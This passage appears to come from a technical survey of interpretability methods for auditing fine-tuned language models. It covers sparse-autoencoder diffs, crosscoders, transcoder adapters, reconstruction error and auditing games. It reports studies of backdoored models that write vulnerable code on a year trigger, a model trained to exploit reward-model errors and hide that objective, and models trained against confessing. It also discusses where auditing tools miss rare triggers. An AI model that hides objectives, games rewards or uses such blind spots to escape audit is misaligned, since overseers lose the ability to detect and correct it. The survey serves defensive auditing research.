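The *backdoor isolation score* combines three rates. Precision is the share of a feature's active samples that contain the trigger, recall is the share of trigger samples on which the feature is active, and the false positive rate is the share of other samples on which it is active. The score is

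(2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

A perfect detector would score 1. But Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall is only 125/500 = 0.25. With a precision of 1 and no false positives, the score is

(2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

The diff-SAEs therefore reached or nearly reached the maximum everywhere. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these values, but also treats the recall of 0.25 as a weakness and suggests combining several features to catch the other 75% of trigger samples. The test is not evidence of this weakness, because the same feature might have caught all the trigger samples at a lower threshold.

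The scores also can't show which diff-SAE is better, because they are at the ceiling. Two dictionaries that separate the trigger samples very differently could each score 0.40. Kumar concludes that 3,840 features are enough and that any middle or late layer will do. Both conclusions may be true, but these scores don't establish them.

The low scores also need explaining, because most of the crosscoders scored well below what a feature unrelated to the trigger would score. Such a feature would be active on about 25 trigger samples and 100 others, giving it a precision of 0.2, a recall and false positive rate of 0.05 each, and a score of about 0.076. The crosscoders' scores come from the best of 30,720 features, which should beat an average unrelated feature by chance alone.

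When all weights were fine-tuned, the crosscoder's score was exactly zero at three layers, meaning that no feature activated on any trigger sample. This would be almost impossible if the features were working normally. Training probably failed for these crosscoders, leaving most or all features inactive on the test set.

Each dictionary was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for the crosscoders of Kassem and colleagues. The crosscoder had about 118 million weights to learn from this text, twice as many as the larger diff-SAE. Kumar also used an L1 penalty, and notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might have narrowed the gap.

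### What the backdoor test means for an audit

Kumar attributes the diff-SAE's success to the trigger moving the fine-tuned model's activations in one consistent direction, which dominates the difference but is a small part of the full activations. Some of Kumar's measurements support this. The variance of the difference was only 0.6% to 0.9% of the variance in activations at layer 14 and about 5% at layer 26. A crosscoder can reconstruct the activations well without representing such a small change.

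After full fine-tuning, the crosscoder did better at layer 26, perhaps because the difference was larger there. Its best feature was active on 125 samples, about 77 of which contained the trigger, so this crosscoder had learned something about the backdoor.

But the test shows only that the diff-SAE has a feature that matches the trigger. Kumar found the feature by scoring every candidate against the trigger labels, then reported its score on the same samples. An auditor would not have those labels and would first have to pick the feature out from thousands of others. Kumar also did not steer the model with the features, so it is unclear whether they affect the code it writes.

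The backdoor was also unusually prominent, appearing in 40% of the fine-tuning examples because smaller shares had not worked well in such a small model. Kumar checked only five completions for each year. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five completions with 2024 and in none with 2023. The LoRA model did so in all five with 2024 and in two with 2023.

### Transcoder adapters

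A diff-SAE at layer 20 covers everything that has changed in the residual stream by that point, whichever layer caused it. *Transcoder adapters* divide the change among the layers that produce it. Hu, Ward and colleagues, in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, place a small transcoder beside each of the original model's MLP blocks and train it to supply what fine-tuning added. In the resulting replacement model, each layer computes

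h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(tuned)(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(base)(h′) + T(h′)

Here T is the adapter, an ordinary transcoder with its own sparse features. Attention and the token embeddings come from the fine-tuned model. The MLP blocks come from the original model and stay frozen, so training changes only the adapters.

Suppose fine-tuning makes the layer 5 MLP block write a new concept to the residual stream, where it stays. A diff-SAE at layer 20 would probably have a feature for that concept. The adapter at layer 20 would not need one if the original and fine-tuned blocks there respond to the concept in the same way. Only the adapter at layer 5 would need one, so the auditor could see where the change began.

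The loss has four parts:

- **Output:** the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the replacement model and the fine-tuned model.
- **Activations:** the squared error of the replacement model's activations at every layer, relative to their size.
- **Bridging:** the KL divergence that results from feeding one model's activations into the remaining layers of the other, in both directions, at a randomly chosen layer.
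- **Sparsity:** an L1 penalty weighted by the lengths of the feature directions.

The bridging loss makes each adapter work alongside the real layers, so that later adapters don't simply correct the mistakes of earlier ones. When Hu and colleagues left this loss out, the activation error stayed low, but predictions got worse when they replaced only some of the fine-tuned model's layers.

### How closely adapters reproduce the fine-tuned model

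Hu and colleagues studied two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Most of their analysis concerns DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose original is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the adapters on about 380 million tokens of reasoning transcripts, with 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers. They then measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

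| Model | Disagreement with the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the original MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with adapters (0.1 active features) | 13.6% |
| The same, with adapters (10 active features) | 9.2% |
| The same, with the MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The last row shows roughly how well any change to the MLPs could do with this training data, which differed from the reasoning model's own. Direct tuning reduced disagreement by 20 points from the 28.5% in the second row. The densest adapters reduced it by 19.3 points, and the sparsest by 14.9. Transcoders that model a whole MLP block typically need 20 to 200 active features, so the change from fine-tuning is much easier to describe than the full computation.

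The replacement models can also write answers of thousands of tokens, which lets researchers test whole responses instead of single predictions. With a mid-sized adapter (1.4 active features), the 7B replacement model averaged 55.2% accuracy across four mathematics and science tests and wrote about 7,200 tokens per answer, but about 8% of its responses broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model. For the second pair, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, the training text was closer to the reasoning model's style, and the adapters nearly matched its accuracy.

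### What the adapter features represent

GPT-5-mini sorted the features of the mid-sized adapter into groups based on the passages that activated them most strongly. About 48% looked like general language features, such as those for punctuation, and 37% concerned mathematics, science or code. Only 9% related to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or checking an earlier step. Hu and colleagues then removed each group from the adapter:

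| Group | Share of features | Change in accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 48% | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |
| Mathematics, science and code | 37% | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| Reasoning behaviour | 9% | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |

The reasoning features had by far the largest effect on length, but removing them reduced accuracy about as much as removing the much larger group of language features. An auditor who read only the features obviously related to reasoning would have missed changes that also affect performance.

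These proportions depend on the text used. Hu and colleagues used only reasoning transcripts, 71% of them about mathematics, to train the adapters and collect the example passages. If fine-tuning had also changed how the model discusses politics, the adapters would have had little chance to learn that change.

It is also unclear how many of the features represent anything new. If a fine-tuned MLP block writes the same information in a slightly rotated direction, the adapter needs features to account for the rotation. These features reflect a real difference in computation, but the difference may be superficial.

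The labels are less reliable for weaker activations. In a detection test, labels based on a feature's strongest examples identified other strongly activating passages with 82% to 84% accuracy (chance is 50%), slightly better than labels for ordinary neurons. Accuracy fell to between 69% and 73% for passages drawn at random from all those that activated the feature.

### Tracing hesitation

The adapters run beside the original MLPs, so researchers can build attribution graphs that show how the new features interact with the original model's computation. Hu and colleagues used this to study why the 7B reasoning model so often writes "Wait" and reconsiders. In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer was 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait".

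The graph led back to adapter features that directly promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and to others that are active only on the formatting at the start of the chat. Hu and colleagues found no adapter features that checked the answer, and the number 70 had no meaningful influence on the new features. They conclude that the hesitation that fine-tuning added is more like a reflex than a response to a mistake. The original MLPs may still do some checking, which the adapters would not show.

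Across all layers, they identified 4,812 features of the first kind and 811 of the second, together about 2.5% of the adapter's 229,000 features. Removing both kinds reduced the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect on hesitation and length.

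The drop in "wait" partly follows from the method, since Hu and colleagues chose most of the features for promoting hesitation words. The reverse experiment is more informative, because it started from the reasoning model with the original MLPs and added back only the selected features. The formatting features alone produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, and the word-promoting features alone 1.5. Together they restored the full 5.5, so the behaviour depends on an interaction that an auditor would miss by testing one kind of feature at a time.

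They also checked the result in the real reasoning model. Subtracting half the selected features' contribution shortened its answers too, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy, while subtracting all of it made the text incoherent. The case is strong evidence that adapters can explain a known behaviour, but it does not show that they would help an auditor discover an unknown one.

### Changes in attention remain unexplained

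Like the transcoders in ordinary attribution graphs, the adapters cannot explain a change in what the model attends to, because they copy the fine-tuned model's attention blocks. In the table of disagreements, using the reasoning model's weights everywhere except in the MLPs reduced disagreement from 39.2% to 28.5% without any adapter.

An auditor can at least check whether the MLPs matter for the behaviour by testing a hybrid of the fine-tuned model with the original MLPs and no adapters. In the reasoning study, this hybrid averaged 29.4% accuracy and about 1,200 tokens per answer, so the changes outside the MLPs did not produce long reasoning on their own. If a hybrid does show the behaviour, the adapters may have little to explain.

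Adapters also take a lot of computation to train. Each set for the 7B model took four and a half days on two A100 GPUs, although that covers all 28 layers. Hu and colleagues estimate that the output and bridging losses roughly triple the computation.

### Adapting transcoders to a medical model

In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) avoided the attention problem by freezing attention and fine-tuning only the MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B on about 24,000 medical examples. They then trained the original model's existing per-layer transcoders further on the same medical data and refined them on a sample of general transcoder training data. These transcoders describe each MLP block's full computation, so an auditor has to compare the two models' attribution graphs to see what changed.

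The adaptation took about a million tokens and 0.2 hours on an H100 processor. Tan and colleagues estimate that training from scratch takes about a billion tokens and 210 hours. They report similar or better accuracy for the adaptation, but their figures for training from scratch come from Anthropic's 18-layer model, not from Gemma, so the comparison is stronger evidence that adaptation saves data and compute than that it matches the quality of training from scratch.

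When Tan and colleagues used the original transcoders in the fine-tuned model without adapting them, the model almost never predicted the right token. This suggests that an auditor should not rely on a frozen set of transcoders. But the researchers do not report how well the same transcoders worked in the original Gemma model, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the failure.

In one example, the original model's graph went from fever through flu and pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis, the wrong diagnosis. After fine-tuning, the graph went from viruses through opportunistic infections and immune deficiency to HIV, the correct diagnosis. Tan and colleagues see this as a move from matching symptoms to causal reasoning. However, they labelled correct and incorrect reasoning by hand in only ten cases, and fine-tuning raised diagnostic accuracy only from 50.8% to 52.3%.

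### Dictionaries for LoRA updates

LoRA fine-tuning keeps the change in weights separate from the original model, so a researcher can study the change without subtracting activations. In *rank-1* LoRA, the simplest form, each added matrix responds to its input along a single direction, so one number describes its activity on each token. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) applies an SAE to all 448 such numbers from a LoRA that makes a model reason at length. A language model judged that 62% of the SAE's roughly 2,000 working features had a single clear meaning, compared with 22% of the original numbers. Many of the features concerned mathematical symbols, formatting or the progress of the reasoning.

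*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) makes the LoRA sparse. Each feature has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the output, and only the k strongest features contribute on each token. The features are the change to the model, so there is no reconstruction error. But the developer has to choose this design before fine-tuning, which makes it unsuitable for an outside auditor who receives a finished model.

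## What reconstruction error hides from an auditor

Every dictionary trained on a finished model's activations has some reconstruction error, unlike a sparse LoRA, which has none. A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) is little reassurance about what this error hides, because FVE is an average over all tokens and the behaviour in question may be rare.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a concept that is active on 1 token in 10,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens. Its share of the total variance is 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001. A dictionary with an FVE of 90% leaves 10,000 times as much variance unexplained. If the dictionary had missed the concept completely, adding a feature that captured it perfectly would raise the FVE to only 90.001%.

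Training favours common concepts for the same reason. A feature for a concept active on 1 token in 100 removes 100 times as much error as one for an equally strong concept active on 1 token in 10,000, so the dictionary is more likely to include it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on them. Two common designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The best design recovered 43%. Unlike real concepts, the artificial ones were independent of each other, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

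### When one direction dominates the score

In many models, the dominant direction that makes SAE training unstable accounts for most of the variance in the middle layers. It comes from very large values that the model writes at a few token positions, often the first, and these values depend little on what the text is about. An SAE rebuilds this direction almost perfectly, which raises its FVE. If the direction's share of the variance is w, then

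unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along the direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

Suppose the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly but fails to explain 30% of the remaining variance. The unexplained share of the total is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 99.7%.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme real case, in which SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVE of 99.96% but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The problem is milder in the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, where the unexplained share is about twice as high outside the dominant direction as overall. Leaving out the first token solves the problem for only some models. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%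 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen.

### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of an SAE's reconstruction error has a regular structure, so an auditor can't safely dismiss it as random noise. In public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, multiplying each activation by a single matrix predicted about half of the SAE's error on it, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. The size of the error was even easier to predict from the activation.

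If a linear map can predict the reconstruction error from the activation, the dictionary may be consistently leaving out some directions. Suppose a dictionary has features for only the first two of three dimensions. The activation (3, 4, 2) then has error (0, 0, 2), and (1, 5, 7) has error (0, 0, 7). A matrix that keeps the third number and sets the other two to zero predicts both errors exactly. Shrinkage could also make the error predictable, but Engels and colleagues found that it explained only part of the predictability.

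They also found that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same text as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant gave a good estimate of a large SAE's error on that token. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a larger dictionary of the same kind as an independent check, because it will probably reconstruct the same passages poorly.

The predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, which suggests that it contains concepts the smaller SAEs had not learned. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call *nonlinear error*, stayed about the same size in middle layers at a fixed number of active features. They trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their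 size.

Simply adding features may therefore not remove the error. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to the unexplained share, where D is the number of features:

0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary with 16,384 features leaves 31% unexplained and one with about a million leaves 22%. The curve never falls below 18.6%, but that limit is extrapolated beyond the measured sizes and applies only to this kind of SAE.

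*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists several possible reasons for the remaining error. Some of what a model represents may not be sparse, and some concepts may lie on a curve that takes many linear directions to approximate. Training can also leave part of the dictionary unused. An L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which in a two-model crosscoder can push one model's whole share of a concept into the error.

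Later studies suggest the choice of training text also matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with Gemma Scope's general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. On clinical text, the specialized SAEs had a smaller reconstruction error, and less of that error was linearly predictable. Part of the predictable error in a general dictionary may therefore consist of specialist concepts it didn't learn because training favoured more common ones.

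The problem extends beyond dictionaries that rebuild activations. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a sparse dictionary that predicts the output of attention heads. In Pythia-160M, this dictionary and an SAE tended to have large errors on the same tokens. The researchers suspect that sparse dictionaries in general fit some of the model's representations poorly.

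### The patching test

None of this shows whether the error contains what fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues tested this for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B by combining parts of the two models' activations and measuring which parts made the model behave like the chat version. The test has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same chat and record their activations at layer 13.
2. Use the crosscoder to split each activation x into its reconstruction x̂ and its error e = x − x̂.
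3. Build a hybrid activation by adding part of the difference between the models to the base model's activation.
4. Put the hybrid in place of the chat model's own activation at layer 13, and run the chat model's remaining layers.
5. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model.

The baseline uses x(base) with nothing added. Two hybrids then add the change in the reconstruction or the change in the error:

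h(reconstruction) = x(base) + [x̂(chat) − x̂(base)]

h(error) = x(base) + [e(chat) − e(base)]

Adding both brackets would give x(chat) exactly. The score for a hybrid is the share of the gap between the baseline and the chat model that it closes:

gap closed = 1 − KL(hybrid) / KL(baseline)

If the baseline's KL divergence is 1 and the hybrid's is 0.41, the hybrid closes 59% of the gap.

Minder and colleagues used 512 chats and reported results for full responses and for the second through tenth tokens, where the two models differ most. Other experiments applied the same test to diff-SAEs on the same two models.

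| Dictionary | Gap closed by reconstruction | Gap closed by error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, full responses | 59% | slightly more |
| Crosscoder, nine early tokens | 78% | far less |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 features | 82% | – |

Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error moved the model towards chat behaviour at least as well as its features did. An auditor who read every feature would therefore still have missed much of what makes the chat model behave differently. On the early tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the features. This suggests that the features capture how the chat model begins a response, such as whether it refuses, better than how it continues.

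Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK scored almost the same as those trained with an L1 penalty. BatchTopK therefore didn't capture more of the change, although it sorted features between the models more reliably.

### Why the two shares need not add up to 100%

The diff-SAE's two scores add up to 118%, and the crosscoder's scores for full responses add up to about 120%. These totals can exceed 100% because KL divergence grows nonlinearly with distance, roughly as the square of the distance for small changes.

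Suppose the base model's activation is 10 units from the chat model's, so the squared distance is 100. The reconstruction covers 5 units and the error covers the other 5, in the same direction. Adding either one leaves 5 units, or a squared distance of 25. Each therefore reduces the squared distance by 75%, and the two reductions add up to 150%.

The total can also be less than 100%. If the reconstruction overshoots by moving 12 units, the error has to move 2 units back. The reconstruction alone leaves a distance of 2 units and closes 96% of the gap. The error alone increases the distance to 12 units and makes the gap 44% larger, so the total is 52%.

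The diff-SAE's error score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that its features miss 30% of the change. The share of the gap that remains after adding the reconstruction is a better guide. Over full responses, that share was 12% for the diff-SAE and 41% for the crosscoder.

### How much the diff-SAE's result proves

The diff-SAE's advantage cannot come from a larger dictionary. The smallest diff-SAE had 2,304 features, as many as the activation has dimensions, while Minder and colleagues' crosscoders had 73,728. That diff-SAE still closed 82% of the gap, even though its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was only 76%.

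Its chat-specific features also had a larger effect. Those with a latent-scaling ratio below 0.3 closed 37% of the gap, and those below 0.6 closed 55%. At the same cut-offs, features from the crosscoder and from an SAE trained on the chat model closed only about 10% to 20% of it.

The full-sized diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in the difference between the models' activations. The SAE trained on the chat model explained 91% of the variance in that model's full activations, so the two figures measure different things. The researchers who trained the diff-SAE suggest that some of the difference it failed to reconstruct was noise with no effect on behaviour.

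The test suits the diff-SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the same difference that the hybrids add. An auditor also wants to understand that difference, so the result is a good reason to prefer a diff-SAE for these two models. However, the result comes from one layer of one pair, and chat training changes a model much more broadly than narrow fine-tuning does.

### Which features close the gap

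Minder and colleagues also used the test to check whether decoder norms identify the important features. They took the 3,176 features of the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest relative decoder norms and split them in half by norm. On the early tokens, the higher half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. An auditor with limited time can therefore start with the features that have the highest norms. Decoder norms are unreliable in the L1 crosscoder, but ranking its features by latent scaling worked almost as well.

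Minder and colleagues used the chat model's real activations at the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This much simpler change needs no dictionary and worked about as well as the top half of the BatchTopK features. The result shows that much of the difference between the two models affects behaviour through a few token positions, but it does not show which concepts the chat model stores there.

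All of these scores leave out some of the difference between the models. Every hybrid, including the baseline, runs through the chat model's later layers, so the gap excludes anything that fine-tuning changed only after layer 13. The scores are also averages over ordinary chats, so a dictionary could close 99% of the gap and still miss a behaviour that appears in none of those chats.

### Better reconstruction, worse results

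Variance is a poor guide to what affects behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers isolated a component of the activation closely tied to the words the model might produce. This component held only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's vector. When they swapped it for another concept's component, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector instead. The experiment used unreleased models, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

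The survey also describes the opposite case, in which the direction with the most variance had no measurable effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

Chess-playing models allow a more direct test, because researchers know which pieces are on the board and can check whether a dictionary has features for them. According to the survey, researchers could recover the board almost perfectly from the activations with simple probes, which scored 0.98, while the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on the same measure. The activations contained the information, but often no single feature represented it. The dictionary design that best preserved the model's predictions was not the best at representing the board.

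In language models, too, a dictionary can reconstruct activations less accurately but preserve behaviour better. *ReSAE* (2026) compares a modified SAE with an ordinary one on Pythia-1.4B. The modified SAE explained less variance at every level of sparsity, but the model predicted text better when its reconstructions replaced the activations at four layers. The lowest loss with these reconstructions was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

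An auditor also can't learn much from reconstruction error about how features work in combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B on three simple language tasks. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often the features' separate effects gave the wrong direction for their combined effect. A direct measure of how well the effects combine had a stronger correlation (0.27 to 0.43).

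The evidence is weaker for two-model crosscoders. Shportko and colleagues found almost no correlation between reconstruction loss and improvement in tool use across their 48 crosscoders (r = 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.36). But an accurate reconstruction should leave the model's tool use unchanged, so a larger improvement doesn't mean the dictionary is better.

### SAEs that detected AI-written text

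Dugan, McDougall and colleagues appear to provide a clear example of worse reconstruction with better results in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, then trained SAEs at four layers of both the original and the fine-tuned model. For each model, a simple classifier used the SAE features to make the same distinction.

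The original model's SAEs left 11% to 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3% to 5% for the fine-tuned model's. The table gives each classifier's AUC, which measures how well it ranks AI-written texts above human ones (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). The last column gives the results for the fine-tuned model used as a detector on its own.

| Test text | Original model's SAEs | Fine-tuned model's SAEs | Fine-tuned model alone |
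|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training text | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| First set of new text | 96.7 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Second set of new text | 95.9 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| Third set of new text | 95.3 | 91.7 | 93.6 |

The SAEs with worse reconstruction did better on all three sets of new text, although on the third the fine-tuned model's SAEs did slightly better by another accuracy measure. Dugan and colleagues see this as further evidence that reconstruction scores may not predict usefulness.

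But the last column suggests that the difference in detection results comes mainly from the models, not from the quality of the SAEs. The fine-tuned model did worse on new text even without an SAE, and the classifier built on its features closely followed the model's scores.

The fine-tuned model's SAEs also needed fewer active features per token, between 7 and 40, compared with 49 to 74 for the original model. Fine-tuning for one narrow task may have removed much of the variety that an SAE would otherwise have to represent. When an auditor compares dictionaries from two models, the one with the higher FVE is therefore not necessarily more complete.

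### What never enters the error

Reconstruction error covers only what a dictionary fails to reconstruct from its input, and an auditor can at least measure it. Other changes do not appear in the error because the dictionary never received them as input.

**Layers the dictionary does not read.** The error at layer 13, like the features there, contains nothing that fine-tuning changed only in later layers.

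Transcoder graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so their error nodes do not cover changes in attention. Dictionaries for attention exist, but the one in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* generally left more variance unexplained than SAEs at the same layers. Its task is harder because it must predict the attention heads' output, while an SAE receives that output and only has to reconstruct it.

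Reconstruction error is measured only on sampled text, so it can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one chat in 10,000, a random sample of 512 chats has only about a 5% chance of including it. Without the trigger, the model computes nothing unusual, so the backdoor adds no reconstruction error.

A related problem arises when the auditor runs the right text but the dictionary wasn't trained on anything like it. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on English educational web pages. It explained 72% of the variance in similar text, but only 57% in chemistry text and 46% in Russian text. An auditor who saw only the first figure would not know that the SAE missed more than half of the variance in Russian text.

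### Checks on the error

The simplest check is to find the direction along which the activations vary most, remove it from both the activations and the error, and recalculate FVE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that this can reveal a large hidden error. If it does, the auditor can train the SAE without that direction and add it back afterwards. This reduced the remaining error by 34% for Qwen but by less than 5% for the other models tested. Neither step addresses the problem of rare concepts, so the auditor should also calculate FVE separately for each kind of text that matters to the audit.

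A second check is to patch the reconstruction error into the model, as Minder and colleagues did. If the error alone makes the model behave more like the fine-tuned version, the features miss part of what fine-tuning changed. The test has worked on a base model and its chat version, where the change was broad. An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour could run the test only on prompts that bring it out, since averaging over ordinary chats could hide the effect. None of the studies in this section tried this on a model with a planted behaviour.

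To find out what the error contains, an auditor can train a second SAE on it. Koriagin and colleagues did this for chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates. They kept the first SAE fixed and gave the second one 1,024 features, with about five active per token. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two:

x̂ = x̂(first) + ê(second)

On Russian text, the FVE rose from 46% to 73%, and the model's loss with the reconstructed activations fell from 4.7 to 2.1. Scores on general text changed by less than 1%. By contrast, training the whole original SAE further on the United Nations debates raised its FVE on those debates to 85% but reduced it on general text from 72% to 52%.

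This is the most promising check for an auditor who already has suspicious text, because the second SAE provides new features to read. But Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each subject, far more than an auditor is likely to have for a rare behaviour. They measured reconstruction and prediction, but did not test whether the new features revealed something that fine-tuning had changed.

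The error ratio from latent scaling has also been tested as a check, but computing it requires a feature from the dictionary, so an auditor cannot use it to find a concept that the dictionary lacks.

An auditor might also hope to use a large error as a warning that the model is doing something unusual. Tests on images give mixed evidence for this. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), a system for finding defects in images scored an AUC of 87.2 with its original data and 83.7 with only an SAE's reconstruction, so the error contained information that helped detect anomalies.

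*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) found that the error left by principal component analysis predicted an image classifier's mistakes better than SAE error did, with an AUC of 76.6 compared with 72.6, even though the SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better. The researchers attribute this to the SAE using different features for each input, so that its errors on similar images lie in different directions and are harder to compare.

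For language models, an auditor could run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and look for passages where reconstruction error grew most after fine-tuning. The studies in this section did not test this. Comparing raw errors could mislead the auditor. Gemma's chat model, for example, has larger activations than its base model, so its errors could be larger even if the dictionary represented both models equally well. The auditor would at least need to divide each error by the size of its activation, then read the passages to see whether they have anything in common.

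## What these tools have found in staged and real audits

Explained variance and patching scores measure properties of a dictionary, but an audit succeeds only if the investigator reaches the right conclusion. To test whether investigators can, researchers give model organisms to people or AI agents who don't know what behaviour was planted.

### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing how it was trained.

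The objective concerned *reward models*, which imitate human judgment to score a chatbot's answers during training. The trainers invented 52 errors in reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about the errors through AI-written documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited errors left out of this second step. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that Haiku was taught that reward models score them highly, so the trainers concluded that it was pursuing high scores in general. They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

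After a period of open investigation, the trainers told each team about one of the behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams could search a sample of the training data, and all three answered correctly. Their key step was finding the few documents about reward-model errors. The fourth team had no training data and failed. The teams also had different levels of access to the model, so the data may not explain the whole difference, but Anthropic considers access to the data crucial.

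The best team used an SAE to find those documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features. One of them was most active on training passages about reward-model errors. Anthropic then found the documents just as well by using the same sentence as the query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The SAE method had at first looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding, but the team didn't need to look inside the model because the sentence and the documents were both about unintended AI behaviour.

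The SAE had a clearer advantage when the search began from the behaviour. Given an omelette recipe with chocolate in it as the query, semantic search returns more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model-error features on and off and showed that these features caused the model to add the chocolate. This is better evidence for SAEs than the 90-minute search, although by then the researchers knew what they were looking for.

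Behavioural tests also gave the teams useful clues. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with text resembling private notes, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Anthropic concludes that the work does not yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice, and warns against ranking methods on the results of four teams. In these examples, the SAE was also used only to examine one model, not to compare it with its original version.

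### Concealment or evasive wording?

An independent researcher later looked for internal signs of concealment in an open copy of this model organism, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The researcher compared 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, one hiding the objective and the other admitting it, by averaging the activations over each answer at layer 50 and encoding the result with a public SAE. The researcher reported that 43 of the 65,536 features were significantly more active for concealment after correcting for the number of features tested.

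However, the two kinds of answer also differ in wording. One of the features is most active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on compliments about the question. Features like these would distinguish the two sets of answers even in a model with no hidden behavior. The researcher checked this by running the original Llama on the same pairs. One feature's difference between the two sets was half as large as in the trained model (0.020 instead of 0.040), another's was larger, and a third's fell from 0.017 to about zero. Only the third feature looks like a product of the training.

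Even that feature may reflect familiarity with the text, because the pairs come from the data released for training the model to conceal its objective. The researcher did not steer with any of the features. The count of 43 may be too high, since one of the five example features misses the stated significance threshold.

### Thirteen sets of tools on the same models

Testing on a single model organism can't establish which tools work best in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools on the 56 models of *AuditBench*. Each of the 14 planted behaviours appears in four models, two that learned it from example chats and two that learned it from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model had milder training against confessing, and the other had a stricter version, called KTO, which also penalized examples of confessions.

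The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 16 attempts for each model and set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and all but one of the sets added another tool:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's turn, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
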